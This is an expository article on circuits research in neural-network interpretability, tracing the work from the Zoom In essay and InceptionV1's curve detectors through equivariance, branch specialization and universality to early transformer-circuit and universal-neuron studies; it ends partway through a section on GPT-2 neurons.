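# Circuits research in neural networks, from Zoom In to the mathematical framework for transformers

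## What a circuit is and how the research began

Circuits research is a branch of interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers choose a network's layout, and an automatic training procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the network can look at those numbers, but for most networks nobody can say what procedure they encode. Circuits researchers try to recover that procedure by looking for the properties of the input that a network represents, and then for the connections through which it computes one property from others. The work began on a network that classifies photographs and moved to language models in 2021.

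### Neurons, weights and directions

A network consists of layers, and in the simplest case each layer is a row of neurons. A neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the previous layer, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds the results together with a constant called the bias. It then applies a simple function to the total, and the result is the neuron's activation. The most common function in image networks is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights stay the same after training, while activations depend on the input.

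Suppose a neuron has three inputs, from neurons that respond to wheels, car windows and fur. Its weights are 1.5, 0.5 and −1, and its bias is −0.5. On a photograph of a car the inputs are 2, 1 and 0, so the total is 3 + 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 3, and the activation is 3. On a photograph of a dog in front of a car the inputs are 2, 1 and 4, so the total is −1, and ReLU makes the activation 0. Someone who knows what the three inputs stand for can tell from the weights that wheels raise the total strongly, windows raise it a little, and fur lowers it.

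Without that knowledge, the same three weights can't be interpreted. Chris Olah, the researcher who started this line of work, said in the 2021 80,000 Hours podcast *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that papers often show the weights of a network's first layer, whose inputs are the red, green and blue of an image. They almost never show weights from deeper layers, because people don't know what the inputs there are.

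Sometimes a combination of neurons tracks an object when no single neuron does. For example, a layer of two neurons might output (5, 2) and (8, 5) on two photographs that contain the object, and (8, 8) and (2, 2) on two photographs without it. The first neuron outputs 8 both with and without the object, and the second outputs 2 both with and without it, so neither tracks the object. The first output minus the second does, because it is 3 on both photographs with the object and 0 on both without it. A weighted combination like this is called a direction because, if the two activations are the coordinates of a point, it measures (up to a scale factor) how far the point lies along the arrow (1, −1). A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can respond to a direction as easily as to a single neuron. A direction is therefore a reasonable unit of analysis, and a single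 neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Image networks mostly use convolutions, in which a neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so it responds to a pattern wherever it occurs. The weights connecting two such neurons form a grid, for example 5 × 5, that shows the relative positions at which the earlier neuron excites or inhibits the later one.

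### Features, circuits and three claims

The field's vocabulary comes from *Zoom In*, an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). They define a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning anything that turns an input into one number. The features they study are directions, and often just neurons. They call a feature "meaningful" if it genuinely responds to a property someone can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear, even if it is noisy.

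Zoom In defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network. Its nodes are neurons or directions, and each edge joins two nodes in adjacent layers and carries the weight between them. When the nodes are directions, that weight is $n_1 W n_2^T$, where $W$ is the matrix of weights between the two layers and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two directions. In the two-neuron example, a later neuron with weights 1 and −1 on the pair connects to the direction (1, −1) with a weight of 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2. A later neuron with weights 1 and 1 connects to that direction with a weight of 0, although it draws on both neurons. Many of the circuits in the early work have fewer than a dozen features.

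The definition of a feature has proved less satisfactory than the definition of a circuit. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then so does an arbitrary mixture of features. Olah objected to this in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a note from June 2022, because a car detector seems importantly different from a "car and cat detector". He suggested that features might instead be the independent units into which a representation decomposes, or the things to which a network would ideally give a neuron each if it had enough of them. Neither definition comes with a procedure for finding the units. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), adds a causal condition that a feature's activation must both predict the presence of some concept and affect how the network behaves. The survey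 also defines a circuit more broadly than the original definition did. Its nodes can be whole components of a language model, and its edges stand for any flow of information between nodes, so a "circuit" in a recent paper may contain no individual neurons.

Olah and colleagues built their essay around three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
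2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different networks and tasks. This is universality.

"Zoom In" called its three claims "deliberately speculative" and said that the first and third were not entirely new. It modeled them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form freely as crystals do, was badly wrong. The comparison was meant to show that a strong statement can be useful even if part of it fails.

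The research programme requires both features and circuits to exist, but it could continue on a smaller scale if universality were false. Researchers would then have to pick a few important networks and start afresh on each, instead of compiling something like a periodic table of visual features valid for many networks. Universality also had the least support of the three claims in 2020. Zoom In described the evidence for it as anecdotal, consisting of a couple of simple features that turned up in several image networks. Detailed case studies supported the other two claims, and the best known of these is on curve detectors.

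Olah and colleagues thought claims about small circuits were worth testing because they could be shown to be wrong. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. The researchers thought claims about the behaviour of a whole network were much harder to test this way. But focusing on small circuits limits the scope of the research. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said the largest circuit anyone in the project had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (weights and biases), at a time when the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

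### How this differs from asking which inputs mattered

In 2020 most interpretability work on image networks used other methods, such as saliency maps. A saliency map estimates how sensitive one output is to each pixel of one image. For a photograph that a network labels "car", the map might highlight the area around the wheels. Barez and colleagues point out that such methods identify influential parts of the input but don't explain how the network represents those parts and uses them from layer to layer. The map cannot show whether the network has a wheel detector, or whether it would still label the image "car" if the wheels were above the windows. The network's weights can show this kind of detail. In the image network studied in *Zoom In*, one neuron responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom, and its connections to the previous layer show this arrangement.

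Olah gives a more general reason for reading weights. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can understand a network by going through inputs one by one. Saliency maps avoid this problem by staying close to a single input. A programmer reverse engineering a compiled program avoids it by reading the program, which is finite however many inputs it accepts. In this analogy, the weights are the program's instructions and the activations are its memory. Reverse engineering a large compiled program is slow and has no set method, and Olah expected networks to be at least as hard.

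According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which were losing credibility at the time. One reason was that some saliency methods turned out to be insensitive to the network's parameters, even though they were meant to explain what those parameters do. The distinction has since become less clear, because researchers now apply the same attribution techniques to features inside a network, and some later circuit methods depend on them.

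### From an image network to language models

In 2018, Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights. Gabriel Goh extended the work, and Nick Cammarata then applied it to larger and deeper circuits. They mainly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. According to Distill, an online journal that Olah had helped to found, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to go through one by one. The plan for the Circuits thread, a series of short articles, was to do this. The series opened with *Zoom In* on 10 March 2020, when its authors were at OpenAI, and ran until April 2021.

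By then Olah had left OpenAI and was starting a company, Anthropic, with several colleagues. Amodei, another founder, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that they made interpretability central to the company from the start and turned it towards language models. The first long result was *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), published on 22 December 2021, which opened a second series, the Transformer Circuits thread. The paper set out to do for language models what the first thread had tried to do for InceptionV1.

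Circuits researchers were not the first to look inside language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that researchers in natural language processing had published analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks since 2016, and by 2019 had both correlational and causal evidence linking attention to syntax. They argue that the circuits approach was new in computer vision, but that it then entered a field already pursuing similar goals and did not engage the people working there. Elhage and colleagues do discuss that earlier work. They say their goal was different because they wanted a mechanistic account from input to output, while earlier papers had described which words attend to which. They concede that most of their mathematical observations were not new in themselves, so the novelty lies mainly in how they used the mathematics.

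A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that alternate between two kinds, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position.

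Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one. The softmax function turns these scores into positive fractions that sum to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The head then mixes information from the positions in those proportions and adds the mixture to the vector at the current position. Saying that a head "attends to" a token means only that the head gives that token a large fraction.

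The other kind of layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, consists of neurons much like the ones described above and processes the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a table of weights called the unembedding converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. After "Barack", a well-trained model gives "Obama" a high probability.

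InceptionV1 has no equivalent of an attention head. In a convolution, training fixes how strongly one position influences another, so the same grid of weights describes the connection between two neurons for every image. In an attention head, the text determines the strength of the connection. The same head may move a lot of information from the third token to the tenth in one sentence and almost none between those positions in the next. The attention score depends on both the token receiving information and the token supplying it, so a list of weights from inputs to one output does not describe it. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the circuits approach had to be "significantly rethought" for language models.

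A second difficulty was that the vector to which transformer layers add their results has no natural axes. Rotating it and adjusting all the weights connected to it to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so there is little reason to expect any single number in the vector to mean something. In a layer with ReLU, by contrast, the individual neurons are natural places to look, because the function acts on each of them separately.

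Elhage and colleagues had much less success interpreting MLP neurons than attention heads, even though these neurons are the part of a transformer most like an image network and seemed the obvious place to continue the old method. Most of the neurons were hard to interpret at all, which they suspected was due to superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons. So they studied small models with only attention and at most two layers, at a time when GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, had 96. They called the omission of MLP layers a major weakness. By their count, these layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

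## How the curve-detecting circuit was read

Curve detectors are neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines and edges. Olah and colleagues used them as a test case because they lie between features that most researchers accepted, such as first-layer edge detectors, and features that many doubted, such as ear or face detectors. They are also easy to experiment on, because artificial curves are easy to draw and only a few layers separate these neurons from the pixels, so a researcher can trace every connection back to the image.

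*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed account of their behaviour. It covers ten neurons in mixed3b, the network's fifth layer. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels at one orientation, and responds less as the curve turns away from that orientation. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the ten neurons in a week but spent months on them.

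Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern the images that make a neuron fire (give it an activation above zero), and three concern its connections to other neurons.

### Which images make the neurons fire

Feature visualization starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise one neuron's activation. For the curve detectors, this reliably produces curves. Because each adjustment is chosen to raise the activation, the curves must cause the neuron to fire, rather than merely appear in the same photographs as the real cause. Cammarata and colleagues also ran a version that rewards differences between the resulting images, and still got curves. This makes it unlikely that the neuron responds about equally to curves and to something unrelated. But these images are made to activate the neuron strongly, and it could respond more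 weakly to other things.

Dataset examples cover those lower levels. Cammarata and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs by the activation of one neuron, 3b:379, which fires in 11% of cases. The photographs with the highest activations contain curves at the expected orientation. Those with low activations contain imperfect curves, such as ones that are too flat or slightly turned. Photographs with pre-ReLU activations near zero mostly show straight lines or no arcs, and the most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees from the neuron's orientation.

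Sorting photographs by activation can mislead, because something other than a curve may be causing the high activations. Many of the photographs with the highest activations show clocks, so 3b:379 could have been a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues checked this by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by its weight to 3b:379. Apart from the bias, the neuron's total before ReLU is the sum of these products, so the products show which inputs raised the total. The researchers turned the products back into pictures, which showed curves.

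Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images by hand as "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" or "opposing curve", without seeing the activations. The labels matched the neuron's activations well. But the result looks weaker given that the neuron doesn't fire most of the time, and usually fires weakly when it does. Most of the ImageNet images that would count as curves seem to activate it weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves.

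Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation by its size, so that one activation of 500 counts as much as a hundred activations of 5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. They suggest that the other 45% consists of labelling errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Some images labelled "unrelated" did turn out to contain faint curves. However, the 55% figure comes from one person's labels for one neuron, and Cammarata found faint curves hard to judge because looking at hundreds of curves causes afterimages.

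For more control, the researchers drew synthetic images of curves and varied their orientation, radius and colour. Some of these simple drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Orientation mattered a great deal, radius much less, and colour and brightness hardly at all.

Because the neurons tolerated different radii, they might have been responding to any shape with a line at the right angle. To test this, the researchers drew two straight lines meeting at a corner and gradually rounded the corner into an arc. The neurons responded to the corners, but their response grew as the shape became rounder. Nobody can draw every possible shape, so the test rules out only the alternatives that someone thought of. It also exposed a weakness in the neurons, whose activation could move by several standard deviations after barely visible changes in orientation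 or curvature.

The fourth argument, joint tuning, concerns the ten neurons as a group. The researchers rotated photographs that made one neuron fire. As that neuron's activation fell, the activation of the neuron tuned to the next orientation rose. This is good evidence that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing.

*Zoom In* said that the curve detectors together cover all 360 degrees, but the measurements in *Curve Detectors* show two large gaps and some smaller ones. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two different orientations, help to fill them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) studied the gaps with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at orientations for which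 no neuron existed. One double curve neuron split mainly into two single-curve features and a double-curve feature, which shrank when Gorton put more pressure on the autoencoder to use few features at a time. These results support the original identification of the curve detectors, but they also show that studying the layer one neuron at a time had missed some curve features.

*'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* applies the methods of physiology to an image network and similarly reports that many of the network's units respond to curved boundaries, with a selectivity approaching that of the best examples in V4, an area of the primate visual cortex.

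### Reading the weights

The fifth argument is that the weights contain a recognisable procedure for detecting curves. The layer before mixed3b, called mixed3a, contains line detectors and simpler curve detectors, and these provide most of the input to the curve detectors in mixed3b. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each later one. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid themselves form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. For an arch-shaped curve, a simplified grid would look like this:

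```
 ·  +  +  +  ·
 +  ·  ·  ·  +
 +  ·  ·  ·  +
 ·  ·  ·  ·  ·
 ·  ·  ·  ·  ·
```

Suppose each plus is a weight of 1, each dot is a weight of −0.25, and the bias is −3. An arch makes the early detector output 1 at the seven positions marked with a plus, so the total is 7 − 3 = 4 and the later neuron fires. A short piece of curve covering only the top three positions gives 3 − 3 = 0. A texture that repeats across the whole area makes the early detector output 1 at all 25 positions, so the total is 7 − 4.5 − 3 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The later neuron fires only when small pieces of curve line up along a larger one and the area around them is fairly empty.

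The real weights have more detail. When the early detector's orientation differs slightly from the later one's, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two align better. When the orientations are opposed, the weights along the curve are negative, so the early detector inhibits the later one.

This inhibition appears to remove what Cammarata and colleagues call echoes, which are weak responses to curves turned by 180 degrees from the orientation a neuron detects. The early detectors in mixed3a have echoes, but those in mixed3b do not. Suppose one early detector outputs 1 for an upward arch and 0.3 for a downward one, and its opposite does the reverse. A later neuron with a weight of 1 from the first detector and −1 from the second gets 0.7 for the upward arch and −0.7 for the downward one. ReLU then sets the −0.7 to 0, so the later neuron has no echo.

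The pattern of weights also rotates with the orientation of the later neuron, a property Olah and colleagues call equivariance. Understanding one of the ten neurons therefore mostly explains the others.

The grids are a simplification, because the two neurons have no direct connection. InceptionV1 first uses a 1 × 1 convolution, which combines the many neurons at each position into a smaller set of intermediate values. A 5 × 5 convolution then combines these values across positions. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together to get one grid for each pair of neurons. This ignores the ReLU between the two steps. For example, an early neuron might have a weight of −2 to an intermediate value, which has a weight of −1 to the later neuron. The product is 2, so the early neuron appears to excite the later one. It does so only until ReLU sets the intermediate value to zero,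 after which more activity in the early neuron has no effect by this route.

The circuit also has many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues didn't understand. They saw no sign of a second procedure that would make the neurons fire for another reason, but accepted that their seven arguments together could not rule out a rare one.

The sixth argument is about how later neurons use the curve detectors. Neurons in the next layer that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from curve detectors, with weights arranged as these shapes would require. This would be a strange coincidence if the mixed3b neurons detected something else. However, the argument depends on describing the later neurons correctly, which can be a matter of judgement. One of these later neurons, 4a:406, looked like a curve detector with odd responses at two other angles. Dataset examples then showed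 that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so Cammarata and colleagues preferred to describe it as a detector for tilted circles.

The circuit also ends well before the network's final classification. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, points out that its output is a neuron that represents a curve, not a label such as "clock". Reading the circuit explains how InceptionV1 detects curves, but not how much the network's classifications depend on them.

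### A replacement written by hand

The last and most demanding of the seven arguments is that if the researchers understood the procedure, they should be able to write it into an empty network and get working curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes this experiment.

The researchers first grouped the neurons in the first five layers into families by what they detect. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical study of the work, describes the sequence they found. The first layer has Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at particular angles. Later layers combine these into rough line detectors, then into line and early curve detectors, and finally into the curve detectors of mixed3b.

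They then used a small Python program to set the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers of a blank network, so that it followed this sequence. In the talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) called the result a "clean room reimplementation", a software engineering term for rebuilding a program without copying its code.

The researchers showed the same synthetic curves to both networks and compared the responses. According to *Curve Circuits*, the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. "Zoom In" had said they "significantly mimic" the originals, and *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* says the two "closely resemble" each other. None of these descriptions includes a number, such as the correlation between the two sets of responses, so it is hard to judge how good the match is or compare it with later attempts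 to rebuild a circuit.

Even so, the experiment tests whether the explanation is missing a step, which the other arguments don't. A network built from an incomplete explanation would probably fail to detect curves, however convincing the explanation sounded. The success shows that the procedure the researchers described is enough to detect curves, but not that the original network uses only this procedure, since different weights can produce similar responses. A match is also easiest to get on simple drawings. The hand-written detectors were less robust to colour and texture than the originals, so some of the weights the researchers left out probably matter for photographs.

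### A feature nobody had guessed

Curve detectors are easy to imagine in advance, and biologists had already found them in animals, so one worry is that researchers understand only the neurons they expect to find. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes an unexpected family of fifteen neurons in mixed3a. Each fires when one side of its field of view has a fine pattern and the other has a smooth or coarse one.

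A typical example is an object in focus against a blurred background, such as the small feathers on a hummingbird's head. The neurons can also fire where the texture changes without any boundary between objects, so they aren't simply boundary detectors. The researchers tested them much as they had tested the curve detectors. In the synthetic images, they varied the orientation of the pattern and the ratio between the two frequencies, and each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations.

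These tests could not show how the neurons come to have an orientation. The weights suggest that the network takes earlier neurons that respond to fine or coarse texture regardless of direction and places them on opposite sides, rather than using earlier neurons that already respond to a change of texture in one direction. Most of the strongest weights come from two groups of neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse, and all the high-low frequency detectors use the same two groups. In a detector for fine texture on the left, the fine group has positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, and the coarse group has the reverse.

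To check that the groups were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns. The method found two weighted combinations of earlier neurons. On synthetic textures, one responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, mostly regardless of the texture's orientation. One earlier neuron fit the grouping imperfectly because it already responds to contrasts in texture, but its weights suggest that the network uses it as another detector of fine texture.

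The next layer seems to use high-low frequency detectors mainly to find the edges of objects. Of the twenty mixed3b neurons most strongly connected to them, eight help detect boundaries. Many of these later neurons respond roughly the same way whichever side has the fine texture, which makes sense for a boundary detector. The researchers learned about this useful visual cue from the network, and similar neurons also appear in other image networks.

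### Claims that an experiment can refute

Olah and colleagues thought interpretability had no agreed way to judge its results. Some researchers wanted benchmarks that score interpretability methods, and others wanted studies of whether explanations help users. Both mainly measure whether a method is useful, and an explanation can be useful without being true. Olah and colleagues proposed that claims should be falsifiable, as in the natural sciences. Claims about small circuits can meet this standard because editing the weights can refute them.

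A researcher could test the explanation of the echoes by setting the negative weights from opposed early detectors to zero. If those weights remove the echoes in mixed3b, the echoes should return. If the neurons still ignored curves turned by 180 degrees, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete. For a small enough circuit, some of these predictions can be calculated.

In his 2020 talk, Olah described a similar edit to a different circuit. InceptionV1 has separate detectors for anim’s heads and necks that face left and right. When the researchers removed the right-facing detector, the network misclassified animals facing right, as their account of the detector predicts. Unlike the curve experiments, this result ties a circuit to the network's final answers. A full test would also compare these errors with those on left-facing animals and with those after removing an unrelated neuron.

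Much of the early evidence was qualitative, and the researchers chose the examples. In the same talk, Olah said that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors both come from those early layers, and the researchers had picked curve detectors partly because they were easy to test. Success with them is weak evidence about the other 7,000 or so neurons. Some of those respond to several unrelated things, like one that Olah and colleagues reported, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

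To critics who considered the research too qualitative to be scientific, Olah and colleagues replied that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result, which Robert Hooke published as drawings of what he had seen through a microscope. The comparison fairly defends starting with careful observation, but it gives no way to tell a correct reading of a circuit from a mistaken one. *InterpBench* (2024), a set of test networks for interpretability methods, calls reliance on qualitative evidence from human-curated circuits "expensive and possibly unreliable". Researchers need networks whose circuits they already know to test whether a method can tell true circuits from false ones, and nobody has that knowledge for a trained network like InceptionV1.

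## Patterns that recur within and across networks

Cammarata and colleagues spent months on ten curve detectors in a network with around 10,000 neurons. At that rate, nobody will explain a whole network unless work on one circuit also helps explain others. This could happen within a network if its circuits share patterns, and across networks if different networks learn similar features and circuits.

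Olah and colleagues called recurring patterns within a network motifs, a term from systems biology for small wiring patterns that recur in large networks, such as the networks of genes that regulate one another. Understanding one motif helps researchers understand every circuit that contains it. *Zoom In* therefore suggested that motifs may eventually matter more than individual circuits, although researchers would first need a solid base of well-understood circuits. Its three examples of motifs were equivariance, unioning over cases and superposition.

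### Transformed copies of one feature

A function $f$ is equivariant if transforming its input changes its output in a corresponding way, so that $f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$, where $g$ is a transformation such as a rotation. For the curve detectors, $x$ is a patch of an image and $f(x)$ is the list of ten activations. Suppose a curve produces the activations (6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2). Rotating the image by 36 degrees, a tenth of a turn, should give (2, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), the same list shifted by one place. The real detectors do this only approximately, because their orientations are unevenly spaced.

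*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes several symmetries in InceptionV1 besides rotation. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers. Some colour detectors differ only in hue. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirror-image pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become more common. The article also includes cases that don't exactly fit the mathematical definition of equivariance, such as detectors for long-snouted and short-snouted versions of the same dog head.

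The weights have a matching symmetry. If $T$ replaces each neuron with its transformed copy, then

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

so the weight between two neurons depends only on how they are related. For example, some neurons detect one hue surrounded by the opposite hue. Each excites the neuron for the same hue in the next layer, tends to inhibit those for slightly different hues, and has weights near zero to those for very different hues. Ten such neurons in each of two layers would have 100 connections, but with exact symmetry a researcher would need to understand only ten of them.

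A network can also create or remove this dependence on orientation. High-low frequency detectors become dependent on orientation through weights that rotate from one detector to the next. Other circuits remove the dependence, as when detectors for green next to purple, each at a different orientation, combine into a neuron that responds to a green centre surrounded by purple, whatever the orientation. The weights in these circuits form the same pattern as those for the high-low frequency detectors, with the inputs and outputs swapped.

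The researchers worried that they might be fooling themselves about the families of neurons they had described in InceptionV1, so they trained a new network in which half the neurons had 16 rotated copies by design and the other half ignored rotation. If the families were real, this network should learn similar ones. It did learn detectors for curves, boundaries, fur parting in a particular direction and sharp protruding curves. The researchers judged the match by eye, and the network, which they had not tuned, classified images very badly. The result supports their list of families but doesn't show how exact the copies in InceptionV1 are. Some families there have missing members, and some neurons have slightly different connections from their supposed copies, so treating a family as one neuron repeated can hide real differences.

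There is now a theoretical reason to expect this motif. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti et al., 2026) proves that if a network's overall function is equivariant, then, under a condition on how far the function determines the parameters, some choice of parameters gives the same function with every layer equivariant. The theorem concerns exact symmetry, so it applies only loosely to a network like InceptionV1.

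### Separate pathways that merge

InceptionV1 has to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog, which may face either way in a photograph. Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways running through three layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, rather than the simplest solution of a neuron detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. The pathways inhibit each other at each step. Neurons in a later layer take input from both and respond to a dog's head facing either way, a pattern called unioning over cases.

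A simplified calculation shows why the inhibition is useful. Suppose a head facing left gives the left pathway an activation of 1 and the right pathway 0.4. If each inhibits the other with a weight of −1, ReLU leaves 0.6 and 0, which add up to 0.6 in the merged neuron. A head facing right gives the same total. If a jumble of dog parts activates both pathways at 0.8, they cancel each other and the merged neuron gets 0. Without the inhibition, the merged neuron would respond more strongly to the jumble (1.6) than to the real head (1.4).

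The merged neuron therefore behaves somewhat like an "exclusive or", which is true when one of two conditions holds but not both. The weights also reflect the position of each part. In the neurons that detect a head with a neck, the head excites the neuron only on the correct side. The real circuit is less tidy than the calculation, because some dog parts also influence the later neurons without going through either pathway.

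### Groups of related neurons

In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) looked for structure on a larger scale. Most of InceptionV1's layers consist of parallel branches, whose neurons can't exchange information until the branches rejoin. Related features often end up in the same branch. All 30 curve-related features in mixed3b are in one branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If features were placed at random, the probability of this would be less than 1 in 10²⁰. In the previous layer, all nine neurons that detect a contrast between colour and black and white are in a branch with 32 of the 256 neurons.

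Both branches use 5 × 5 convolutions, which are larger than those in the neighbouring branches, so convolution size might explain the grouping. Voss and colleagues doubted that it was the whole explanation, because the two layers contain fairly similar features but their 5 × 5 branches specialise in different ones. They suspected a feedback loop in training. Once the first part of a branch computes curves, later neurons in that branch can use them easily, which makes it more useful for the first part to compute them.

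The same division of features can appear in different networks. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has two branches in its first layers. One learns black-and-white edge filters and the other learns colour detectors. The same split appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, divide the early layers of other architectures into two branches, or train on Places, a dataset of scenes, instead of ImageNet. Even in versions of InceptionV1 whose first two convolutional layers have no branches, the main pattern in the weights between those layers separates colour from black and white, so branches may make an existing division easier to see.

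At first, the evidence for branch specialization was weaker in later layers. Voss and colleagues found AlexNet's later branches hard to distinguish from noise. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) has since reported examples in five later layers of InceptionV1, using learned features instead of single neurons.

### What would count as universality

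The recurring division in AlexNet is one piece of evidence for universality, the third claim in *Zoom In*. The essay's own evidence included curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in the image networks AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The researchers had also seen a couple of low-level features in networks trained on Places and in simple convolutional networks they trained from scratch. They called this evidence anecdotal, and they didn't know whether these features were typical or exceptional.

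Earlier researchers had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but a correlation doesn't show that two neurons detect the same thing. Suppose one network has a fur detector and another has a dog detector. In a set of 1,000 photographs, 100 show dogs and another 10 show fur without a dog. If the fur detector fires on all 110 and the dog detector fires only on the 100 dogs, their correlation is about 0.95, even though a fur coat would activate only the fur detector. Two neurons that do detect the same feature may also compute it in different ways. Olah and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to identify the same features in several layers of several networks, and then show that the weights between those features have the same structure.

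*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the universality claim. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share common principles but that each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

### Small networks with a known set of solutions

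Chughtai and colleagues tested both versions on a task whose possible features can be listed mathematically. Each network received two operations from a group, $a$ and $b$, and had to output their combination, $ab$. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a polygon or the 120 ways of reordering five objects.

The researchers worked out a procedure that solves the task for any finite group. It converts each operation $a$ into a matrix $\rho(a)$ and multiplies $\rho(a)$ by $\rho(b)$ to get $\rho(ab)$. It then scores every possible answer $c$ by adding up the diagonal entries of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. The correct answer, $c = ab$, gets the highest score because it makes this product the identity matrix.

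Adding hours on a clock is a simple case. Each hour can be treated as a rotation of 30 degrees, so 5 is 150 degrees and 9 is 270 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The score of each answer is twice the cosine of its distance from 60 degrees, so 2 o'clock scores 2, 3 o'clock scores about 1.73 and 8 o'clock scores −2. The procedure works equally well if each hour is a rotation of 150 degrees, so two networks can follow it with different rotation matrices. Mathematicians call each of these sets of matrices a representation, and every finite group has a limited number of basic ones.

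Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, using two architectures and four sets of random starting weights for each. All the networks used a version of the procedure. In one network trained to reorder five objects, the scores predicted from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Removing the product matrix for the more important representation raised the loss, a measure of error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

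In 50 runs on the same group, most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. Which ones they learned differed between runs, as did the order in which the representations appeared during training. Networks often learned more complicated representations, though the researchers had expected them to learn the simplest ones. The researchers concluded that their results supported weak universality and contradicted the strong version.

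Later work casts doubt on whether even the procedure is universal. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews studies in which different training settings led to different circuits for modular addition (clock arithmetic with any number of hours). Several of these circuits could coexist in one network. It also cites a study of networks trained on reordering tasks, which found circuits based on subsets of the group, known as cosets, rather than the representations that Chughtai and colleagues had found.

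### Neurons and features in language models

Language models have no such list of possible solutions, so most researchers compare activations. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, conditions that favoured universality. For each neuron, they searched every other model for the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens of text. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation, averaged across the other models, exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

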